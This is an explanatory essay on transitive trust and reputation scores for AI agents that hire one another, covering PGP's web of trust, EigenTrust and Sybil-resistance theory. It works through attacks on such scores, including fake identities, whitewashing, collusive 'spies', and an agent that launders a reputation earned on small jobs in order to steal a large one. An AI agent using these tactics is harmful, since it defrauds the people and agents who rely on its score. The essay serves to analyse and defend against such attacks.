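# Transitive trust scores among AI agents and the lessons of earlier reputation systems

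## How trust scores are passed along, and how they are attacked

A transitive trust score rates a stranger by following other participants' ratings. If A trusts B and B trusts C, then A has some reason to trust C, though usually less than B has. Since the 1990s, designers have built such scores for encrypted email, file-sharing networks and online communities. The scores now have a new use among AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, because these agents have started to hire and pay one another.

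*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to produce a financial report. The agent hands the search for company filings to a second agent, the extraction of figures to a third, and the trend analysis to a fourth that can run code. If those specialists belong to other firms, the first agent has to choose among sellers it has never dealt with, and it may have to pay before it can tell whether the figures are right. The payment itself is easy. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, describes a protocol called x402 in which a server answers a web request with a price, and the agent pays and repeats the request. The survey also cites an unaudited estimate of more than $3 million in deals between agents on a single platform, Virtuals, with no escrow or verification.

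An agent with no experience of a seller has to rely on what others report. A certificate might establish who the seller is, but as Yu and Singh (2002) pointed out in *An Evidential Model of Distributed Reputation Management*, knowing a party's identity is no reason to believe it will act in your interest. In their design, an agent that meets a stranger first checks its own records, and if it finds nothing, it queries its neighbours. Each neighbour either reports its own dealings with the stranger or refers the agent to another agent that might know.

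Tomašev and colleagues want markets for AI agents to have reputation systems that are "sybil-resistant" and "manipulation-proof". There are decades of evidence on whether a score passed through intermediaries can meet that standard, but the question is still open.

### Edges, paths and decay

A trust edge is a recorded statement, rating or payment by which one participant gives another some amount of trust, say from 0 to 1. A transitive trust score comes from following these edges through intermediaries. The simplest method multiplies the edge values along a path and applies hop decay, a further reduction for each step away from the source. If A trusts B at 0.8, B trusts C at 0.9, and trust halves at every hop after the first, then A's score for C along that path is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36. If C fully trusts D, A's score for D is 0.18.

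Time decay similarly reduces the weight of older ratings. With a half-life of 30 days, a rating of 0.8 counts as 0.4 after a month and 0.2 after two. Some designs use cut-offs instead of gradual decay. In their simulations, Yu and Singh limited referral chains to six steps and kept only the latest ten responses from any agent, but a witness at the end of a long chain counted as much as a nearby one. A drawback of time decay is that an agent that cheated last year can wait for the evidence to fade. An honest agent's good record also fades while it is idle.

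A trust score can be global or personalised. A global score is one number per participant, the same for everyone who asks, while a personalised score is calculated starting from the asker's own trust edges and so depends on who asks. Jøsang (2007) uses this difference in *Trust and Reputation Systems* to distinguish trust systems, which give the asker's subjective view, from reputation systems, which give the public view. Global scores are easier to publish and compare, but an attacker who raises one raises it for everybody.

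Both personalised and global scores need a starting point. A trust root is a participant who is trusted from the start and from whom other trust is derived. In a personalised score, the asker is the natural root. The operator of a global score has to either pick some roots or count every participant's ratings equally, which gives a fake participant's ratings as much weight as an honest one's.

### Why trust does not simply pass along

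Multiplying trust scores along a path assumes that trust can be passed on, but often it can't. In Jøsang's counterexample, Alice is happy to have Bob babysit and Bob has a mechanic he trusts, Eric, but it doesn't follow that Alice should trust Eric with either her child or her car. Jøsang calls trust "conditionally transitive" and sets two conditions. First, the job at the end of the path must fall within the scope of every earlier edge. Second, every edge except the last must be referral trust (trust in someone's recommendations), and the last must be functional trust (trust in someone's work). If Alice wants a mechanic, she needs Bob to be a good judge of mechanics, but he doesn't have to be able to mend a car himself.

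Working systems often blur this distinction. Jøsang concedes that they may have to, because detailed information is hard to get and the mathematics becomes unwieldy. Yu and Singh, however, kept two ratings for each acquaintance, one for its own conduct and one for its ability to refer others to trustworthy agents. A payment record is usually evidence only for the rating of conduct. If A paid B for a good translation, that is evidence about B's translations, but treating it as evidence about B's judgment of other translators requires an extra assumption.

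Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *The Thirteenth International Workshop on Trust in Agent Societies* (AAMAS, 2010), make that assumption explicit. A must believe that someone trustworthy at a task is also trustworthy at evaluating others who do it. That belief is reasonable when a good conference organiser recommends another organiser, but not when a good doctor recommends a mechanic.

A recommendation from an honest and excellent judge can still mislead, because people's reliability depends partly on their relationship with the person relying on them. In an example from *Living in an Impossible World* (Christianson, 2013), Bob recommends Carol's garage to Alice after superb service, but Carol served him so well because she fancies him, and Alice gets a worse deal. Similarly, a software seller that looks after its big repeat customers and neglects everyone else would collect honest but misleading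 ratings.

Subcontracting also makes a good result weaker evidence about whoever did the work. In an example from Falcone and Castelfranchi, John trusts Mary to organise a scientific meeting, and Mary gives the registration desk to Peter. The meeting goes well, but John still has little reason to hire Peter directly, because Mary may have covered for Peter's mistakes. An agent that coordinates several specialists could hide their weaknesses in the same way.

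Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, objected to any account of trust that lets Bob add to Alice's trust assumptions without her agreement, or even her knowledge. Christianson later pointed out that if transitivity works as a rule of inference, Bob's private decision to trust Rob makes Alice trust Rob, even if Alice believes that Rob is an attacker. Reliance, however, does pass along a chain. If Alice relies on Bob and Bob relies on Carol, then Alice relies on Carol whether she knows it or not. But if Alice can check the work she relies on, she needn't trust anyone.

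I don't

 know this seller, but someone I know does: a transitive score amounts to roughly that. It is testimony, and A can reasonably weigh it along with the price and the stakes. An agent with instructions to pay anyone who scores above 0.7 skips the weighing and is back to the automatic transitivity that Christianson warns against.

### Four ways to attack a score

The description so far assumes that participants are honest. A dishonest participant can secretly run several identities, called Sybil identities, and have them rate one another highly. Separate parties can produce the same false ratings by colluding. Checking that every identity has a different owner would therefore stop Sybil identities but not collusion.

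In whitewashing, a participant escapes a bad record by dropping the identity that carries it and returning under a new one. Reputation laundering uses a good record that was earned honestly. An agent might fill a thousand one-cent requests for data, then use the resulting score to win a job worth thousands of dollars and botch or steal it. Jøsang's condition about scope would block this, but a single score per agent does not record scope.

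In a personalised score, the ratings that fake identities give each other, however high, have no effect until an honest participant trusts one of them. A trust edge from an honest participant to one controlled by an attacker is called an attack edge. Much of the security of a personalised score depends on how hard attack edges are to get and how much trust can flow through each.

### One party posing as many

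Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a large network can't defend itself by keeping Sybil identities out unless a central authority vouches that each identity belongs to a separate party. Douceur was writing about peer-to-peer systems, where a user who stores copies of a file on several machines for safety gains nothing if they are all the same machine.

The argument runs as follows. Without an authority, two strangers can prove that they are two only by doing something that one couldn't do alone. A network might demand a reply within a short time, or the storage of a large amount of incompressible data, or the solution to a puzzle that takes a known amount of computing. Douceur shows four weaknesses in such tests:

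- An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten participants.
- If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can reuse the same machine for one identity after another, without limit. (Storage is a partial exception, because the tester can keep asking to see the data, at the price of tying up most of everyone's disk.)
- If the network admits anyone whom a set number of existing members vouch for, an attacker who can pass the test that many times can then vouch for unlimited fakes. Where three vouchers are enough, four times the resources of the weakest member will certainly do.
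- If honest members don't coordinate when they test, even the weakest attacker can show a different identity to each group of them. With 1,000 honest members and a requirement of ten vouchers, that makes 100 identities.

The third weakness is the most serious for transitive trust, which relies entirely on vouching. Avoiding all four would require participants to have nearly equal resources, the whole system to test everyone at once, and the number of participants required to vouch for another to exceed the number of faulty ones. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic at scale. AI agents probably make the problem worse, because many honest agents run on the same underlying model, so similar behaviour is poor evidence that two of them share an owner.

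Under Douceur's result, an authority can still guard against fake identities, though a system's reliance on one can be easy to overlook. For example, a system that identifies machines by their internet addresses depends on whoever allocates the addresses. Tomašev and colleagues explicitly rely on an authority, a central directory that ties each agent's cryptographic key to the verified legal identity of its owner. The result also allows for a system that requires money or other resources for each identity, but this only limits attackers to as many fakes as their resources allow.

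### Why newcomers start low

Identities that are easy to create cause problems even if nobody uses two at once. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modelled a community whose members meet in random pairs each round and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two cheats get nothing. When a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. Anyone can look up the full history of any name. Each round, some players leave and newcomers replace them.

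Cooperation can sustain itself when players have permanent names. Players punish whoever cheated in the previous round, so a cheat gains one point now and loses two in the next round, if still playing. Cheating therefore brings no net gain on average as long as no more than half the players leave each round. When players can change names freely, a cheat can take the two points, avoid punishment by returning under a new name, and be treated like any other newcomer.

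One remedy is to have newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players for a while, which makes an established name worth keeping. This lowers the players' combined payoff, because when an established player cheats a cooperative newcomer, the two earn a total of 1 point instead of the 2 they would have earned by cooperating.

Cleverer schemes, such as distrusting newcomers only when a veteran misbehaved in the previous round, work in theory but fail once a few players are malicious or someone occasionally makes a mistake. Friedman and Resnick proved that under those conditions no equilibrium sustains substantially more cooperation than dues-paying does. Their model even assumes that the public history is always true, which makes cooperation easier to sustain.

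When agents can freely create new identities, none has to keep a trust score lower than a newcomer's. If unknown agents start at 0.5, an agent that falls to 0.3 will register again. Yu and Singh distinguished having a bad reputation from having none, and noted that with the threshold for trust at zero, an agent may cooperate with a newcomer. A whitewasher, which sheds its bad reputation by registering again, could exploit that setting to be trusted as a newcomer.

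Charging for new identities helps. Feldman and Chuang found that tit-for-tat, which copies a partner's last move, is stable against whitewashers only if new identities cost enough. But Friedman and Resnick pointed out that an entry fee shuts out honest participants who stand to gain little. They preferred a certificate that gives each person one pseudonym per community, not linked to their real name. Someone still has to make sure nobody gets two certificates for the same community, so this brings back a central authority, though one that gives participants more privacy.

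### Twenty fakes and one weak link

A small example shows how the way a system combines paths can matter more than decay. A trusts B at 0.2, perhaps after one small purchase that went fine. B is an attacker. B creates *n* Sybil identities and vouches for each at 1.0, and each of them vouches for a target, T, at 1.0. Trust halves at every hop after the first, so a single path from A through B and one fake to T carries

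0.2 × (1.0 × 0.5) × (1.0 × 0.5) = 0.05.

If the system adds paths together, T's score is 0.05 × *n*. Twenty fakes bring it to 1.0, which is full trust and five times the trust A placed in B.

Steeper decay doesn't fix this, because it limits how far trust travels but not how many paths there are. Suppose trust falls to a tenth at each hop instead of a half. Each path then contributes 0.002, and B needs 500 fakes instead of 20, which is no obstacle if fakes take no effort to create.

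A gentler way of combining paths slows the attack but doesn't stop it. Yu and Singh use a rule from the mathematics of evidence that combines two favourable witnesses, at 0.8 and 0.9, into a score of 0.98. Under that rule, twenty paths of 0.05 give T a score of about 0.64, and sixty give about 0.95. The rule assumes that the witnesses have distinct evidence, but B's fakes don't, because B controls them all.

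If A takes only the best path, the fakes are useless. B can get T a higher score by vouching for T directly, which gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and no number of extra identities raises it. But A also ignores honest agreement, so twenty independent customers who all recommend T count for no more than the most trusted one. Maximum flow is a compromise. It measures the most trust that can pass from A to T when each trust edge has a fixed capacity, which counts separate paths but never lets more through B than A's original 0.2.

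Even the best-path rule caps each identity's score separately, so B can vouch for a hundred targets at once and each of them scores 0.1. If that is enough for A to risk a small payment, T can take the money and vanish, and B can vouch for a replacement the same day. Lowering T's score then achieves nothing, so A has to lower its trust in B.

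## The PGP web of trust

Phil Zimmermann developed the encryption program Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in the early 1990s. PGP uses transitive trust only to establish who owns a key. Each user has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to that user, and a private key that decrypts them. To write to Blake, Alice needs Blake's public key, and she may have to get it from a public directory. The handbook of GnuPG, a free program that follows the same standard as PGP, describes an attack in which Chloe makes a key with Blake's name on it and gets Alice to use it. Chloe then intercepts Alice's messages, reads them, encrypts them again with Blake's real key and sends them on.

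Alice can prevent this by comparing the key's fingerprint, a short code computed from the key, with Blake in person. She then signs Blake's public key with her own private key. Her signature lets her detect later tampering and shows others that she has checked the key. Robert J. Hansen, who maintained GnuPG's FAQ, gives a real example in *SKS Keyserver Network Under Attack* (2019). He had checked John Hawley's key face to face, and Hawley had done the same with H. Peter Anvin. If Hansen looks up Anvin and finds several keys under that name, he can pick the one that Hawley signed.

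Websites handle the same problem through certificate authorities, organisations that browsers trust to vouch for keys. In PGP, each user decides whose signatures to trust. The network of signatures is called the web of trust.

### When GnuPG accepts a key

GnuPG separates two judgments about every key, validity and owner trust. Validity is confidence that the key belongs to the person named on it. Owner trust is Alice's opinion of how carefully that person checks other people's keys before signing them, a form of what Jøsang calls referral trust. Alice can be certain that a key is Blake's and still think Blake checks other people's keys carelessly. She sets owner trust by hand to unknown, none, marginal or full, where full means she considers the person's signature as good as her own.

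By default, according to GnuPG's *Validating other keys on your public keyring*, the program accepts a key as valid if it meets two conditions:

1. Alice has signed it herself, or one fully trusted person has signed it, or three marginally trusted people have. The signers' own keys must be valid too.
2. The chain of signatures from Alice's key to this one is no more than five steps long.

Users can change these numbers. Validity has a cut-off instead of decaying with each hop, so a key five steps from Alice can be as valid as one she signed, but no key beyond that is valid.

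Suppose Alice has checked and signed the keys of Ben, Carla and Dev, and trusts each of them marginally. All three have signed Elena's key, so GnuPG accepts it as valid. Alice knows Elena is careful, so she gives her full owner trust. Elena has signed the key of Farid, whom Alice has never met. One fully trusted signer is enough, so GnuPG accepts Farid's key as well.

Then Alice sees Dev sign a stranger's key without looking at any identification, and she lowers Dev's owner trust to none. Elena's key now has two marginal signers instead of three, so it is no longer fully valid. Elena's signature stops counting and Farid's key loses its only support, even though Alice still thinks Elena is careful and nobody has complained about Farid. Dev's own key stays valid because Alice checked it herself. If she raises Ben's owner trust from marginal to full, Elena's and Farid's keys both become valid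 again.

All of this happens on Alice's computer. Other people who rely on Dev learn nothing from her discovery.

The rule protects well against fake signers. *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust* (Ulrich, Holz et al., 2011) considers an attacker, Mallory, who creates many false identities and has them all sign a fake key in Bob's name. However many identities Mallory creates, their signatures don't help validate the key for Alice unless she has deliberately given those identities owner trust, which she is unlikely to do for strangers.

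However, the protection depends on Alice choosing signers one at a time. In 2013 Philip Jägenstedt suggested giving marginal trust to every key in the world and raising the number of signers required, so that an attacker would have to deceive that many people. *How to find and verify a trust path?* (Jägenstedt, 2013) quotes the developer Daniel Kahn Gillmor's reply that one person can hold many keys. Even under the default rule, someone who held three keys that Alice trusted marginally could satisfy the three-signer requirement alone.

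### How far the signatures reached

Most PGP users never took much part in the web of trust. In January 1996, according to *PGP Web of Trust Statistics*, only about a third of keys had a signature from another key. Ulrich and colleagues analysed a copy of the public key directories from December 2009 and found about 2.7 million keys. Only 325,410 of these were usable and had given or received a signature.

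The most important part of the network was the strongly connected set, the largest group of keys in which a chain of signatures leads from every key to every other. It held 44,952 keys, fewer than 2% of the total. Its members could also find chains to about 92,000 keys outside the set, but most people outside it could verify few keys or none.

Within the set, the average shortest chain was 6.07 steps, which is longer than GnuPG allows. The best-placed key could reach 40,100 others within five steps, and three-quarters of keys could reach no more than about 30,500. Many keys had only one or two signatures, too few for validation by three marginally trusted signers, so anyone who hadn't checked such a key in person needed a fully trusted signer.

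Even these figures are upper limits, because Ulrich and colleagues could see who had signed whose key but not anyone's owner trust. A chain of five steps passes through four other people, and if Alice relies on that chain alone, she must fully trust all four to check identities. Probably very few users had rated enough people to reach tens of thousands of keys.

The network had hubs, many of them in Debian, a volunteer project that produces a version of the Linux operating system. According to a 2008 description quoted in Holschuh (2011), the 25 best-connected keys all belonged to people involved with Debian. But the set did not depend only on its hubs to stay connected. When Ulrich and colleagues deleted the 240 best-connected keys from their copy, about 40,000 keys remained strongly connected. They had to delete about 5,000 to halve the set. Removing three organisations that had signed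 keys in bulk left 42,455.

These tests show that chains survive when keys disappear, but a busy signer who certifies a false key is a worse problem than one whose key is lost. Everyone who fully trusts that signer will accept the false key, however many other chains exist.

### Junk signatures on the keyservers

PGP users usually found one another's keys on keyservers, public directories that exchanged their contents so that each held a full copy. In the early 1990s the designers worried that governments would force operators to replace people's keys, so, as Hansen recounts, they decided that keyservers would never delete anything. If an operator removed or altered a key, the next comparison with another server would restore it.

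Anyone could add a signature to anyone else's key, and the key's owner couldn't refuse or remove it. A signer could withdraw a signature only by adding a second one that cancelled the first. In late June 2019, unknown attackers used this design to attach almost 150,000 junk signatures to Hansen's key. They also attacked the key of Gillmor, who counted about 55,000 junk signatures on it in *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding*, which he wrote as dkg.

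The attack made real keys unusable, but it didn't make any false key valid, since nobody had given the junk signers owner trust. GnuPG had to work through every signature and could hang for so long that users couldn't do anything else with it. Gillmor found that checking his signature on a software release took 145 seconds of processor time, when it would normally take much less than one. Hansen feared that if attackers flooded the key of a company that distributes Linux, administrators who refreshed their copy of the key would no longer be able to verify updates, and so could not install them.

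Developers had known about the weakness for more than a decade, and someone had already added about 5,000 junk signatures to the key of Werner Koch, GnuPG's principal author. The weakness was hard to fix because no one was in charge, so every keyserver operator would have had to adopt the repair. Nobody in the keyserver community felt qualified to overhaul the software, either. Hansen told high-risk users to stop using the network immediately.

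In July 2019 GnuPG released version 2.2.17, which by default ignores other people's signatures on keys it downloads from keyservers. In the accompanying note, preserved in Arch Linux's copy of the patch, Koch acknowledged that this made keyservers unusable for obtaining web-of-trust keys. Users could restore the old behaviour or share signed keys by other means. The new keyserver that Hansen and Gillmor both recommended didn't distribute third-party signatures.

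According to a report by the Linux news site LWN, quoted in a reader's comment there nearly two years later (2019), Koch thought the web of trust was inherently broken because only some technical people could understand it, it didn't scale, and its signatures exposed who had met whom and when. He preferred trust on first use, in which a program accepts the first key it sees for a person and warns the user if a different one appears later. This requires no intermediaries, but it doesn't protect the user if the first key is false.

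### Debian and the Linux kernel

Key signing has lasted in a few communities that need it. In December 2025, a member of a security mailing list asked whether anything actually used the web of trust. Another member gave Debian as an example, since it still held key-signing parties, and Funk (2025) added the Linux kernel.

Debian's members are volunteers spread around the world, and the project has no employees. In *Insights on the large-scale deployment of a curated Web-of-Trust*, Wolf and González Quiroga argue that passwords are too weak for Debian's needs and that a central authority doesn't suit such a flat organisation. They also consider an ordinary web of trust insufficient by itself. Debian instead curates one and requires people to be connected to it before they can join.

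The Linux kernel developers built their web of trust in 2011, when many of them had to re-establish their credentials with kernel.org, the project's main site. Anvin (2011), in *kernel.org status*, asked them for keys that other developers had signed. A newcomer now needs signatures from two existing kernel developers, and Konstantin Ryabitsev of the Linux Foundation maintains the collection of keys. The *Kernel Maintainer PGP guide* describes this collection as a replacement for keyserver networks that have "gone mostly dark". But it says that very few people understand the web of trust, and it recommends combining PGP with trust on first use. It suggests that developers who find it daunting to build their own web fetch keys automatically from kernel.org, over a connection that a certificate authority vouches for.

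These cases are good evidence that key signing can work among people who meet at conferences and share a reason to be careful. They are weaker evidence that it can work without any authority, because in both projects someone decides which keys belong in the official collection. A newcomer who fools two developers still needs that person's approval. Douceur's argument about fake identities gives a reason to expect this arrangement.

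### Proposed replacements

The Linux Foundation, which supports kernel development, wants a better system than the PGP web of trust. Its chief executive, Jim Zemlin, asked for one in October 2024, after an impostor had spent two years becoming a maintainer of XZ, a widely used Linux utility. *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF* (2026), from the foundation's LF Decentralized Trust project, identifies two faults in the existing web. The graph of signatures is useful only if it is public, which exposes relationships that people may have reason to hide. The web also requires manual work that is justified for the kernel but too much for tens of thousands of other projects.

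In the proposed system, two developers who know each other use software agents to open a private channel, and each signs a "relationship credential" for the other. A community such as the kernel project can also issue membership credentials, which a developer could show to another project. A membership credential counts as proof of personhood only if the community issues no more than one per person. The designers plan to use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without disclosing anything else, so that developers could show they are real people without revealing who they are.

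This would deal with the public graph and much of the labour. As in the one-pseudonym scheme that Friedman and Resnick favoured, somebody must still make sure that no one collects two credentials, which the cryptography can't do. The new connections are easy to make. In an early trial at an event in February 2026, 200 attendees formed more than 650 with one another in a day, but they probably didn't check each identity with the care expected at a key signing.

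The kernel had not switched by October 2026. LF Decentralized Trust aimed to have a version ready for maintainers to review on 8 October. In the abstract for *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*, a conference talk scheduled for 7 October, Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026) described the PGP web as the system in use "today" and promised to demonstrate that their alternative was ready to adopt.

Mitchell Hashimoto took a simpler approach in *Vouch* (2026). AI tools had made it so easy to submit plausible but poor code that the effort of contributing no longer filtered out people who didn't understand the software. With Vouch, a project keeps a plain text file of people whom its trusted members have vouched for or denounced. Each project decides who may vouch and what the consequences of being vouched for or denounced are. The terminal program Ghostty uses the system, which Hashimoto describes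 as experimental.

A project can choose to admit everyone except the people it has denounced, but those people can then return under new identities (whitewashing). Requiring a vouch prevents this, though it also makes it harder for honest beginners to join.

Vouch also lets projects read one another's lists, so someone trusted in one project is automatically trusted in the next. This is riskier than passing along a PGP signature, because a vouch is a judgment of conduct or ability, and projects set different standards. A contributor who fixes spelling mistakes well in one project might be allowed to propose changes to security code in another.

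Within weeks, rosslazer's *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files* described a program that collects the files from across the code-hosting site GitHub and computes a weighted score for each user. Vouches count for more if they come from projects that many GitHub users have starred as a mark of approval. The next step was to let projects use this data to approve contributors automatically. Hashimoto had let each project set its own policy, but a project that relied on the index would be accepting a global score. An attacker could then try to raise their score by getting a vouch from whichever popular project gave them out most carelessly.

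### Identity, private opinions and their cost

A PGP signature certifies much less than a vouch. When Ben signs Elena's key, he certifies only that the key is hers, and he could honestly do the same for a known swindler. Owner trust concerns only how well someone checks identities. Every link in a chain is therefore about the same job, which meets Jøsang's condition on scope, and Ben can do that job in a few minutes with a passport and a fingerprint. But a valid key is poor evidence that its owner will behave well. Affinidi, a company helping to build the kernel's proposed replacement, draws that lesson from XZ, arguing that a patient attacker only has to become someone the community trusts. Its own system has the same limit, because the attacker could be a real person with a genuine credential who patiently earns that trust.

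Signatures are public, but GnuPG keeps owner trust private. It stores the ratings in a separate database and leaves them out when Alice exports a key. Its handbook explains that trust is subjective, so Alice and Carla can reasonably disagree about Dev. Privacy also makes it easier to rate people frankly. If Dev could have seen his rating, Alice might not have lowered it, even though she thought he was careless, because she wanted to avoid a quarrel. Elena's key would then have stayed valid because of a signature Alice didn't trust.

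Keeping the ratings local also avoids the automatic transitivity that Christianson warned against, in which one deceived friend could bring in all of Mallory's identities as trusted signers. Under GnuPG's rule, a fully trusted friend's mistake can cause Alice to accept a false key, but GnuPG ignores that key's signatures on other keys until Alice rates its owner herself.

The drawback is that Alice has to do the rating herself. Ulrich and colleagues considered it infeasible for a user to judge everyone in the web, and thought people could make reasonable assessments only along short chains through their own social contacts. An AI agent that deals with thousands of strangers would have to automate those judgments, and would then lose the manual step that keeps Mallory's fakes out.

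## EigenTrust in file-sharing networks

EigenTrust automates the judgment that PGP leaves to its users. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed it for networks such as Gnutella, where users, called peers, download files directly from one another's computers. Some peers answered almost any search with decoy files that someone had tampered with or that didn't work. Blocking decoys one by one was hopeless because a peer could produce as many as it liked. EigenTrust tries to identify the peers that supply them, without relying on a central authority or knowing who anyone is.

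EigenTrust gives each peer a global score calculated from all peers' download histories. It is closely related to PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages by the links between them.

### From downloads to scores

After each download, a peer rates the supplier +1 if the file was good and −1 if it was fake or the transfer broke off. The peer's local rating of that supplier is the sum of these scores. Suppose Alice has had eight good files and two bad ones from Ben, three good and one bad from Carla, and four bad ones from Dev. Her local ratings are 6 for Ben, 2 for Carla and −4 for Dev. EigenTrust sets negative ratings to zero and divides the others by their total, so Ben gets 0.75 of Alice's trust, Carla gets 0.25 and Dev gets none.

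This last step, normalisation, gives every peer exactly one unit of trust to share out, so a cheat can't give an accomplice a rating of a million. But it loses information. Dev, who cheated Alice four times, gets the same zero from her as someone she has never met. The shares are also relative, so two suppliers with equal shares could both be excellent or both be mediocre. Fan, Liu and colleagues pointed out in *EigenTrust++* (2012) that some information is lost even before normalisation. A supplier of 10,000 good files and 9,980 bad ones has the same local rating, 20, as a supplier of 20 good files and no bad ones.

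Alice could judge strangers by asking the peers she trusts and weighting each answer by her trust in the peer who gives it. If she then asks those peers' acquaintances, and so on outwards, her view eventually covers the whole network. Other peers who do the same converge on the same scores. A peer's final score is the trust that others place in it, weighted by their own scores. This method assumes that someone who does a job well also judges others well, an assumption that Falcone and Castelfranchi spelled out. Kamvar and colleagues thought it likely that peers who supply honest files also report honest ratings.

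The full method adds trust roots, perhaps the network's designers or its first few members. Each round of the calculation replaces the old scores with

t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap.

Here t is the list of all peers' scores, which add up to 1. C is the table of normalised ratings, with one row per rater. Cᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, so multiplying it by t adds up the trust each peer receives. The list p divides one unit of trust among the roots and gives everyone else zero. The constant a is the fraction of all trust that goes back to the roots each round. If Alice's score is 0.10, her normalised rating of Ben is 0.75 and a is 0.15, she passes 0.85 × 0.10 × 0.75, or about 0.064, to Ben. A peer that has given no positive ratings is treated as trusting the roots. The calculation starts from p and repeats until the scores settle, which took fewer than ten rounds in a simulated network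 of 1,000 peers.

The formula also describes a random walk through the network. At each step, the walker jumps back to a root with probability a. Otherwise, the walker picks the next peer at random, in proportion to the current peer's normalised ratings. A peer's score is the share of time the walker spends there. The chance of taking *k* steps from a root without jumping back is (1 − a)ᵏ, so EigenTrust has hop decay built in.

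A peer that calculated its own score could lie about it, so the network assigns each peer several "score managers", other peers that calculate the score instead. It chooses them by passing the peer's address through a set of hash functions, each of which gives an effectively random position in the network. Peers therefore can't choose whose scores they manage. Anyone who wants a peer's score asks all of its managers and takes the majority answer.

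If everyone downloaded from the highest scorer, that peer would be overloaded and newcomers would never get a chance to earn trust. EigenTrust picks a supplier at random, with probability proportional to its score, and 10% of the time tries a peer whose score is zero. Newcomers start at zero and nobody can score less, so whitewashing (rejoining under a new identity) doesn't improve a cheat's score.

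### How much trust a closed group can collect

Suppose that some attackers rate only one another and that none of them is a trust root. Honest peers send the group a share e of their trust, perhaps because a few members have supplied good files. Let x be the group's share of all trust. Each round, the group keeps (1 − a)x of its own trust and receives (1 − a)e(1 − x) from outside. The scores settle when these add up to x, which gives

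x = (1 − a)e / (a + (1 − a)e).

The formula does not include the number of identities, so for a fixed e, five attackers collect the same total trust as five thousand. The group still collects more trust than honest peers send it, because a walker that enters the group can leave only by jumping to a root, which takes 1/a steps on average. With no roots, a is zero and the group eventually collects all the trust.

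The table shows the results when honest peers send the group 2% of their trust.

| a | Attackers' share of all trust | Trust that has travelled three steps or fewer from a root |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 28% | 19% |
| 0.15 | 10% | 48% |
| 0.30 | 4% | 76% |
| 0.50 | 2% | 94% |

A large value of a protects well against closed groups, but it concentrates trust near the roots. At a = 0.5, the roots hold at least half of all trust, and trust shrinks to about 3% of its starting value by the time it reaches an honest peer five steps away. Such a peer may score no better than a cheat. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (2018) describes a similar trade-off between resisting spam and distorting the ranking, and reports that every ranking method in the literature did badly on at least one of the two.

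The formula limits the group's total, but an attacker can still use fakes to move trust towards one favoured identity. In *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, Traupman (2007) simulated attackers who exchanged ratings with their own Sybil identities, and found that 50 fakes more than doubled an attacker's score. The fakes return trust that would otherwise go to other peers. With a = 0.15 and e = 0.02, an attacker who gives all its trust to honest peers holds 1.7% of the total. If it instead gives all its trust to one fake, which gives it back, the attacker's main identity holds 5.5%.

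### The 2003 simulations

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in a small simulated network. For the simplest attacks, it had 60 ordinary honest peers and three trust roots, and cheats made up as much as 70% of the network. The cheats connected to the ten best-connected peers to see as many searches as possible. Honest peers supplied a bad file by mistake 5% of the time.

In the first test, cheats worked alone, supplied only bad files and gave high ratings to any other cheats they came across. About 10% of downloads were bad with EigenTrust running, mostly because honest peers made mistakes.

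Next, the malicious peers formed a collective, a chain in which each gave all its trust to the next. When they made up 40% of the network, about 87% of downloads were bad if peers chose suppliers at random, compared with about 10% if they used EigenTrust. The paper bases its claim that the system works even when 70% of peers belong to a malicious collective on this test.

That claim is true of the simulation but easy to overgeneralize. The cheats never supplied a good file, so honest peers had almost no reason to trust them, and e was close to zero. The formula then gives the group almost no trust, whether it makes up 7% of the network or 70%. The simulation also assumed that the scores were calculated correctly. In the actual design, according to the paper, a collective of more than 40% of peers could influence the majority votes among score managers.

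Cheats did more damage when they also supplied some good files. In a network of 53 honest peers and 20 cheats, the damage was greatest when half the files the cheats supplied were good, which made 28% of all downloads bad. The drawback for the cheats is that they have to store and upload good files, which they want to keep off the network. If more than half their files are bad, they also lose their positive ratings in the long run.

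In the last simulated attack, 40 cheats in a network with 63 honest peers split into two groups. One group, the spies, supplied only good files but gave all their trust to the other group, which supplied only bad ones. When the cheats made 500 good uploads, they caused about 5,000 bad downloads, compared with about 2,500 for partly honest cheats who made the same number of good uploads. EigenTrust still did better than choosing peers to download from at random.

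Kamvar and colleagues also discussed two attacks that they didn't simulate. In one, an attacker creates thousands of identities, uses each for a single bad upload and then abandons it. EigenTrust sends 10% of downloads to peers with a score of zero. The fake identities would take nearly all of those downloads, so honest newcomers would rarely be chosen. They suggest making each new member solve a puzzle that a computer can't, but this wouldn't help if the honest members are AI agents, because they couldn't solve it either.

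In the other attack, a peer sends a virus once in every hundred uploads. After a hundred files its local rating is 98, so it looks excellent. The paper concedes that EigenTrust doesn't address this attack, but argues that the attack mattered less in 2003 because people mostly shared music and video.

### Why the spies matter most

The other attackers tend to be exposed over time, because each eventually supplies a bad file and gets a bad rating. A spy supplies good files, so nobody has reason to rate it badly. When Alice downloads a file from a spy and gives it a good rating, her rating is accurate. The false information is in the spy's own ratings of the cheats, which Alice has no way to rate. EigenTrust uses one number both for how well a peer supplies files and for how much its opinions count. In Jøsang's terms, the spy gains functional trust by supplying good files, and EigenTrust treats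 it as referral trust.

The spies provide good service to raise e in the closed-group formula. If this attracts 5% of honest peers' trust, the whole group ends up with 22% of all trust at a = 0.15. The group can replace its cheats, since the spies can vouch for new ones.

Later simulations confirmed the weakness. In *New Metrics for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Donato, Paniccia and colleagues (2007) judged that EigenTrust handled lone cheats, collectives and partly honest cheats, but performed badly against spies. *Applicability of Trust Management Algorithm in C2C services* (2023) reports worse results, with attackers' scores continuing to rise rapidly after the attack began, whether they were partly honest or used spies.

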